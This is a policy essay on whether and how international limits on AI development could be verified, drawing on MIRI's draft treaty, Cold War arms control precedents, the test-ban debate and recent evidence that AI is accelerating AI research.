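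The draft is unusually explicit about enforcement. Members could respond to credible evidence of a superintelligence project with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes, even against countries outside the agreement. A country leaving the agreement would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

### Objections to the draft

Many existing models exceed the proposed cap, though people could continue to use them. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. None had caused a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and that better algorithms will make a 10²⁴ FLOP model more capable by the time an agreement starts. These are good reasons to leave a margin, but they don't establish how large it should be, and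 Scher and colleagues accept that negotiators may choose different numbers.

Critics also object that restricting research would slow AI safety work, since more capable models could help with it, and they doubt that governments would keep to such an agreement for decades. Scher and colleagues question whether early human-level systems could be trusted with safety research, and call relying on them an irresponsible gamble. They are less confident about how long the agreement would last, acknowledging that it might fail and that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the deal.

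Scher and colleagues also concede that the United States would give up its lead in AI, that inspections might leak secrets, and that governments could abuse their new powers of surveillance. On the last concern, they argue that the alternative is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. If states keep their chips, a country that broke the agreement could start a large training run quickly. If states instead destroyed all AI chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI.

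*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* mentions milder steps that would keep the option of a shutdown open, but advises against them because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand". Scher and colleagues add that delay lets chips spread and gives states time to build secret facilities. Developers may also use that time to build models that can automate AI research, in which case inspectors would have to monitor what models do as well as how developers train them.

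That last problem may already exist. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that AI did a growing share of its research. The conference version of Scher and colleagues' paper, published in July 2026, still describes the proposal as technically sufficient if implemented today. That now seems optimistic, since they also say that dangerous uses of an existing model are much harder to detect than the training of a new one.

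They agree that governments don't yet have the political will. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) replies that political will often appears suddenly, for example after a crisis or near miss. It also describes a gradual route. The two countries would first track their chips and exchange information, then give notice of major training runs, then test verification methods together while they negotiate limits. On that route, some testing would come before the limits. The draft's limits could start without finished tools, but MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the draft without preparation.

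### Restrictions on research

A fixed cap on training gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be trained under a 10²⁴ FLOP cap in about four years. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research into better general-purpose training methods, ways to spread training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips.

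Checks on computing power are of little use here. Scher cites a study of the technical innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s. Eight H100s is half the size of the smallest cluster that would have to be registered under the MIRI draft, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small. Inspectors have one advantage, because researchers eventually need more chips to find out which ideas are worth pursuing. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones.

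Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking research restrictions. Some would apply to known AI companies, which might have to let a trusted AI system search their code for forbidden work, or accept full-time auditors like the inspectors stationed at American nuclear power plants. Others would search for secret projects. One of the most promising is to examine all training code on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might invent a better algorithm on a few chips, but it couldn't use the algorithm on a large monitored cluster without revealing it. The team could still use the algorithm at a large hidden site, so the check's effectiveness depends on how well inspectors can find hidden chips.

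The law itself would deter many people. Scher guesses that criminal penalties, social stigma and the loss of investment would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the estimate speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, even the 10% figure would extend the four years in the earlier example to about 42. But automation could undo this effect, because once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project needs chips but hardly any people whom the law could deter.

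### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most effective ways to find secret projects. Governments can make reporting safer and more attractive. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, as the MIRI draft does.

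How much these programs would yield is very uncertain. If each of *n* people in a secret project has an independent chance *p* of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p*, each person's chance of exposing the project in a given year, is 0.1%, a project with 1,000 people has a 63% chance of exposure in a year, one with 100 people has about 10%, and one with 20 has 2%. If *p* is 0.01%, the chance for 1,000 people falls to about 10%. Nobody knows what *p* is, and a state would try to lower it by choosing its most loyal staff and threatening them with severe punishment.

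Interviews have a similar weakness because they can fail if people lie convincingly. Chemical weapons inspectors already have the right to question staff at the sites they visit. Scientists haven't established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, so a suspicious reading might justify another inspection but would be poor evidence of a violation.

National technical means are a state's own intelligence tools, such as satellites and signal interception. They don't require the other side's permission, although arms control treaties since the early 1970s have often protected them. Like those treaties, the MIRI draft forbids countries to interfere with each other's tools or deliberately hide things from them. Secret AI research would probably be harder to find than a secret weapons program, because its only substantial physical inputs are data centers and chips.

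### Two agreements from 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I agreements and the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, neither of which included on-site inspections. SALT I worked tolerably well, but the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale.

SALT I included a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range land-based missiles, and let each side add submarine launchers only within limits and in exchange for older ones. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, because silos take a long time to dig and are hard to disguise. Neither could reliably count the warheads inside a missile, so the negotiators limited launchers. Both countries then fitted more warheads to each missile, and their arsenals grew during the freeze. The limit was easy to verify but left out much of what made the weapons dangerous, and a cap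 on AI chips would have the same flaw if algorithms kept improving.

National technical means did detect a serious violation of the companion treaty on missile defenses. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet government didn't admit the violation until 1989. Detection didn't guarantee a quick remedy, but the United States learned of the radar before it was finished.

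The Biological Weapons Convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. It provided no inspectors. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The United States had already renounced these weapons in 1969, so it thought it had little to lose. The Soviet Union expanded its program, partly under cover of a civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the truth only in 1992.

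The program is also a warning about relying on whistleblowers. It employed tens of thousands of people, and if 30,000 of them had each had a 0.1% chance per year of reporting it to the West, the West would have received about 30 reports a year. Western governments had strong suspicions, especially after Sverdlovsk, but they didn't get a detailed account from a senior insider until the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, another senior official, later said he had believed that the Americans had a secret program too, a belief that gives staff less reason to report their own side's cheating.

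The two agreements differed most in what they limited. SALT I limited large objects that stood outdoors and took months to build. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, whether work was allowed depended on its purpose, and banned work could look much like vaccine research and take place inside ordinary buildings. Small-scale cheating was also less dangerous under SALT I. Each superpower had more than a thousand launchers, so a few hidden ones would hardly have changed the balance, whereas a small stock of a deadly germ could do great harm.

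AI limits can resemble either agreement. A ban on training above 10²⁷ FLOP is fairly close to the missile freeze, at least until algorithms improve, because breaking it with 10,000 hidden H100s would take eight years. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP is closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, because someone could break it in a month with 1,000 chips in a building that looks like a supermarket. Restrictions on research are even closer to the Convention, since a few people with eight chips can violate them, and inspectors would have to judge what the work was for.

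## Does verification first mean indefinite delay?

The charge against verification gates is that they postpone limits indefinitely. It rests on five premises:

1. A binding limit needs adequate verification before it takes effect.
2. The tools for adequate verification don't exist yet.
3. No organization has both the mandate and the money to finish them.
4. Governments won't pay for the tools until they intend to adopt a limit.
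5. AI will become dangerous before the tools are ready.

If all five are true, no limit will be adopted until the verification tools are ready, the tools won't be developed until there is a decision to have a limit, and AI will reach the dangerous level before either is in place.

The claim that every limit needs better verification first is the weakest of the five, because how much verification is adequate depends on the limit. Inspectors could already check that chips are switched off, or that a site holds no more than a set number of them. The claim is much stronger for rules about what chips compute, which would allow more useful work than shutting chips off or capping their number.

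Whether the verification tools exist depends on who is trying to cheat. In the Center for Humane Technology podcast episode *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist of IFP says that existing chip security features, combined with human inspections, could potentially support a basic regime within 12 months. He calls this regime "extremely brittle" because anyone willing to tamper with the chips could break it. He estimates that about 10,000 inspections a year, roughly three times the IAEA's number, would give 90% confidence that the world's AI chips are where they should be. The inspections would verify only the chips' location. Janet Egan of CNAS, the other guest, thinks equipment that could withstand a sophisticated state is well over a year away.

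The complaint about mandate and money was accurate in early December 2026, when nobody appeared to have announced the consortium that IFP proposed. But one budget decision could change that, and companies could start without it. Fist suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic verify each other's work at a trial data center, which would give governments more reason to trust the methods.

Nuclear test monitoring is the best evidence that governments will pay for verification tools before a limit binds them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force. Yet the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) found that most of the treaty's seismic stations were running, and that its network for detecting radioactive particles and gases had gone from almost nothing to nearly complete in ten years. More than 150 countries had signed the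 treaty by 1999, so the limit was one that many governments intended to adopt. But the Council also concluded that the United States needed to monitor foreign tests with or without a treaty, so the country had its own reasons to want the data.

On-site inspection, which has little use outside a treaty, was further behind. AI verification may develop in the same uneven way. Governments and companies will pay for tools that also help customers or help enforce export controls, as Nvidia's location checks do. Fist proposes encouraging this by letting companies export powerful chips to more countries if the chips have verification features. Funding for a network tap in a rival's data center seems less likely before the two governments are seriously negotiating.

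### How fast AI is progressing

Fist says many people at the leading labs expect that within 18 months AI will be able to design and build its own successors. New chips would take at least two years to make up most of the world's computing power, even if engineers had a finished verification design today, which they don't.

Evidence from METR makes the labs' expectation harder to dismiss. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck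 that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

If AI progress is twice as fast as before, a two-year wait for verification would contain as much progress as four years once did. But Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, so two years might contain anywhere from 2.2 to 5.8 years of progress at that pace. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main reasons for METR's conclusions.

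Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, considers its implications in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labor and chips for experiments. In a simple model where these two inputs matter equally, the labor speedup has to be the square of the algorithmic one, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. If faster research produces AI that speeds up research further, what Cotra calls a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

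OpenAI's data show an even sharper change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.02 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen at about 0.16 a year. At the new rate, it falls as much in seven or eight weeks as it used to in a year.

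Both accelerations may have ordinary explanations. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, responded to METR's report by pointing out that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, when AI agents were not good enough to have caused it. Anthropic may have made the same change a year later. *gw's Shortform* (2026), also on LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. If these explanations are right, there is less reason to expect the acceleration to compound, though Anthropic's models would still be improving at the faster rate.

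Faster progress also does not necessarily mean danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

Whether the tools come too late depends on which forecast is right. If AI research is fully automated by 2028, as leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated, monitoring equipment ready in 2030 will come too late. If automation takes until 2032, as in METR's simple forecast, an effort that started now could finish in time, but one that waited two more years for a political decision probably couldn't.

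### The case for waiting

An unverified limit restrains honest parties more than dishonest ones. A company with thousands of employees, in a country with a free press and independent courts, would struggle to break an agreement secretly. A government that controls its press and punishes leaks could do so more easily, which would make the limit effectively voluntary for that government. Axios reports that US labs and policymakers already fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

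A limit also makes cheating more rewarding. A secret project with 5% of the leader's computing power would fall behind in an open race, but it could eventually take the lead if everyone else stopped. Honest states might not notice, particularly if the agreement had made them less watchful.

Finally, a failed agreement can damage later ones. Senator Richard Lugar made this argument against the nuclear test ban in *Statement by Senator Lugar (R-IN) in Opposition of the CTBT* (1999). Lugar, a Republican, had supported treaties on intermediate-range missiles, long-range missiles and chemical weapons, but he warned that purely symbolic arms control breeds cynicism and weakens support for measures that work. If governments have only one good chance at an AI agreement, it may be worth waiting until they can make it work.

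### A break-even comparison

Both arguments fit into one comparison. Suppose governments can either adopt a limit now, with the checks they have, or wait for better ones. Starting now is better when

harm averted during the wait > chance of cheating × chance of missing it × loss if it succeeds

The harm and the loss have to be measured on the same scale, but any scale will do. With a 50% chance of cheating, a 70% chance of detecting it in time and a loss of 10, the expected loss from cheating that isn't detected in time is 0.5 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.5. Governments should start binding limits now if doing so would avert more than 1.5 units of harm. These numbers are illustrative, and people disagree most about the loss.

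| What a small secret lead is worth | Loss if cheating succeeds | Threshold with 70% detection | Threshold with 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little, because others soon catch up | 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A serious advantage | 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Lasting dominance | 100 | 15 | 5 |

If an early limit would avert 2 units of harm, governments should start at once, even with 70% detection, as long as a small lead is worth little or gives only a serious advantage. If a small lead brings lasting dominance, they should wait until detection exceeds 96%. Two people who agree on how good the tools are could therefore still disagree about whether to wait, because they disagree about what a small lead is worth.

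A decisive lead would also tempt more states to cheat, which raises the threshold further. But waiting might not produce an agreement in that case either, because verification can't create a shared interest in restraint where there is none. Daley points out that if a lead in AI were decisive, the leading state would have little reason to accept monitoring that weakened its advantage.

There is little evidence on whether small leads are decisive. The AI Futures Project estimates that a project with a tenth of the computing power would take about six times as long, which suggests that a small hidden project could not easily pull ahead of large legal ones. This is less reassuring if the legal projects have stopped. METR's findings bear on both sides of the comparison. If AI improves twice as fast, waiting does more harm, but a cheater also gains more in the months before anyone notices. If the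 harm and the gain both doubled, the choice would stay the same.

The comparison leaves out some losses. A blunt limit stops useful work, so governments should subtract the value of that work from the harm averted. A rival might also pull ahead openly during the wait, which adds to the harm. Cheating can do damage even when inspectors catch it. If each exposed violation did 2 units of damage by discrediting later agreements, that would add 0.5 × 0.7 × 2 = 0.7 and raise the original threshold from 1.5 to 2.2.

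### The test ban in the US Senate

On October 13, 1999, the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would have extended the 1963 test ban to underground tests. The treaty needed a two-thirds majority, but only 48 senators voted for it and 51 voted against. *Senate Rejection of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved* (Dannheisser, 1999) describes a mixture of partisanship and conviction in the vote. Only four Republicans supported the treaty, and no Democrat voted against it.

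Lugar objected that the United States could not detect explosions below a few kilotons, and that a country could muffle a test in a cave. An inspection would need 30 votes from the treaty's 51-member Executive Council, and the inspected country could put 50 square kilometers off limits. The parties didn't agree on what counted as a nuclear test, and he thought sanctions were unlikely to stop a determined violator. Lugar also doubted that the United States could keep its own weapons reliable without testing. The program meant to replace tests was unproven, and he didn't expect it to be fully operational until perhaps 2010.

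The Congressional Record for the debate quotes a supporter who conceded that verification would never be perfect and argued that the Senate should ask whether the country would be better off with or without the treaty, which is essentially the break-even comparison. It also records Senator Smith of New Hampshire replying to such arguments that the United States could not verify anything its adversaries were doing.

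In 2012 the National Research Council found that the treaty's network could detect explosions well below one kiloton anywhere in the world. It also judged that disguising a test as a mining explosion had become harder since 2002. Egan says the network has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The Council also thought the United States could keep its arsenal safe and reliable without testing if it paid for the necessary work. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) summarizes the report as finding that both monitoring and the weapons program had turned out better than people anticipated in 1999.

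This progress answered only some of the objections. The one-kiloton figure applies to explosions that nobody has tried to muffle. The Council thought inspectors would probably find evidence of a test above 0.1 kilotons, but only if they knew where to look and the host didn't obstruct them, which Lugar doubted. Better seismographs also didn't address the objections to the voting rule or the definition of a test. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* later argued that the problems of 1999 remained and that the problem of maintaining the arsenal had worsened.

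Verification was never the only obstacle to US ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A statement by the Senate Republican Policy Committee, reproduced by International Information Programs, was mostly about the safety and effectiveness of American weapons. Senators who opposed the treaty on those grounds had no reason to change their votes when monitoring improved, and the United States has still not ratified it.

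### The Biological Weapons Convention protocol

The members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention spent much of the 1990s trying to add the inspections it lacked. Government experts reviewed 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993 and concluded that some of them, especially in combination, could help. From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations.

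In July 2001, the Bush administration rejected the draft protocol and said that further changes would not make it acceptable. It argued that the protocol would not catch or deter violators, and would expose biodefense work and drug companies' secrets. It also feared that the protocol would weaken controls on exports of dangerous materials and equipment.

These were serious reasons. A small laboratory can produce germ weapons with the same equipment it uses for vaccines, and its staff can clean the equipment before a visit. Visits to declared sites wouldn't reveal secret ones, and a visit that found nothing might make a violator look innocent. Supporters replied that the protocol was meant to make cheating harder and riskier, not to guarantee detection. They also pointed out that the United States had pressed for less intrusive visits, then rejected the draft partly because it was too weak.

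The administration proposed alternatives, including national criminal laws and a stronger UN procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks. But it didn't say what level of detection would make a protocol acceptable, so researchers had no target. Twenty-five years later, the convention still has no inspectorate.

Demands for verification don't always lead to indefinite delay. The United States insisted on inspections for the INF Treaty and got them, and Lugar supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because its inspections were harder to block. In both cases, governments had turned the demand into detailed procedures that the other side could accept or refuse.

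### What a real condition would contain

A government that sincerely wants to wait for verification can show it by committing in advance to a standard, a budget, a date and a fallback. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Element | Open-ended condition | Condition that governments can meet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Reliable" verification | In hostile tests, inspectors detect 90% of undeclared training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP at declared sites within 30 days |
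| Budget | A call for more research | A fixed sum from each government every year until the deadline |
| Date | None | January 1, 2029 |
| Fallback | More waiting | Operators switch off all chips above an agreed number unless inspectors can verify their use |

The standard has to stay fixed unless both sides agree to change it. Otherwise, opponents can raise it whenever the tools improve. Funding also has to last. The National Research Council complained in 2012 that declining funds for university research were endangering test-ban monitoring and the training of new specialists.

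The test ban shows why a date isn't enough. Lugar's estimate of 2010 for the weapons program proved roughly right, but nothing obliged the Senate to vote again once the program had matured. The treaty itself can't enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and only 26 had done so by October 1999. It has no fallback that would let it take effect without all 44, so any one of them can delay it indefinitely by not ratifying.

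A fallback changes who loses from delay. Under an ordinary verification gate, companies can keep developing AI while the tools are unfinished, so those that oppose limits benefit from slow research. Under Jakub Pachocki's proposal, to which Kaplan replied, labs couldn't cross a limit until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, so slow safety research would hold them back. Pachocki's milestone concerns safety, but governments could apply the same principle to verification by imposing a modest limit first and loosening it as the tools improve.

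Someone also has to judge whether the tools meet the standard, and neither rival will trust the other to do it. Egan cites a 2020 trade dispute in which China held up Australian lobsters because they supposedly contained traces of metals. Australia tested the lobsters and found nothing wrong, but its results didn't settle the dispute. Egan therefore wants experts from countries with less at stake to help check AI verification.

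Even a well-designed fallback might not bind a government that changed its mind. Switching off a large share of a country's chips would be expensive, and leaders who reached the deadline without working verification tools would be tempted to extend it. A milder fallback, such as a freeze on adding chips to the largest sites, would restrain AI development less, but governments would be more likely to carry it out.
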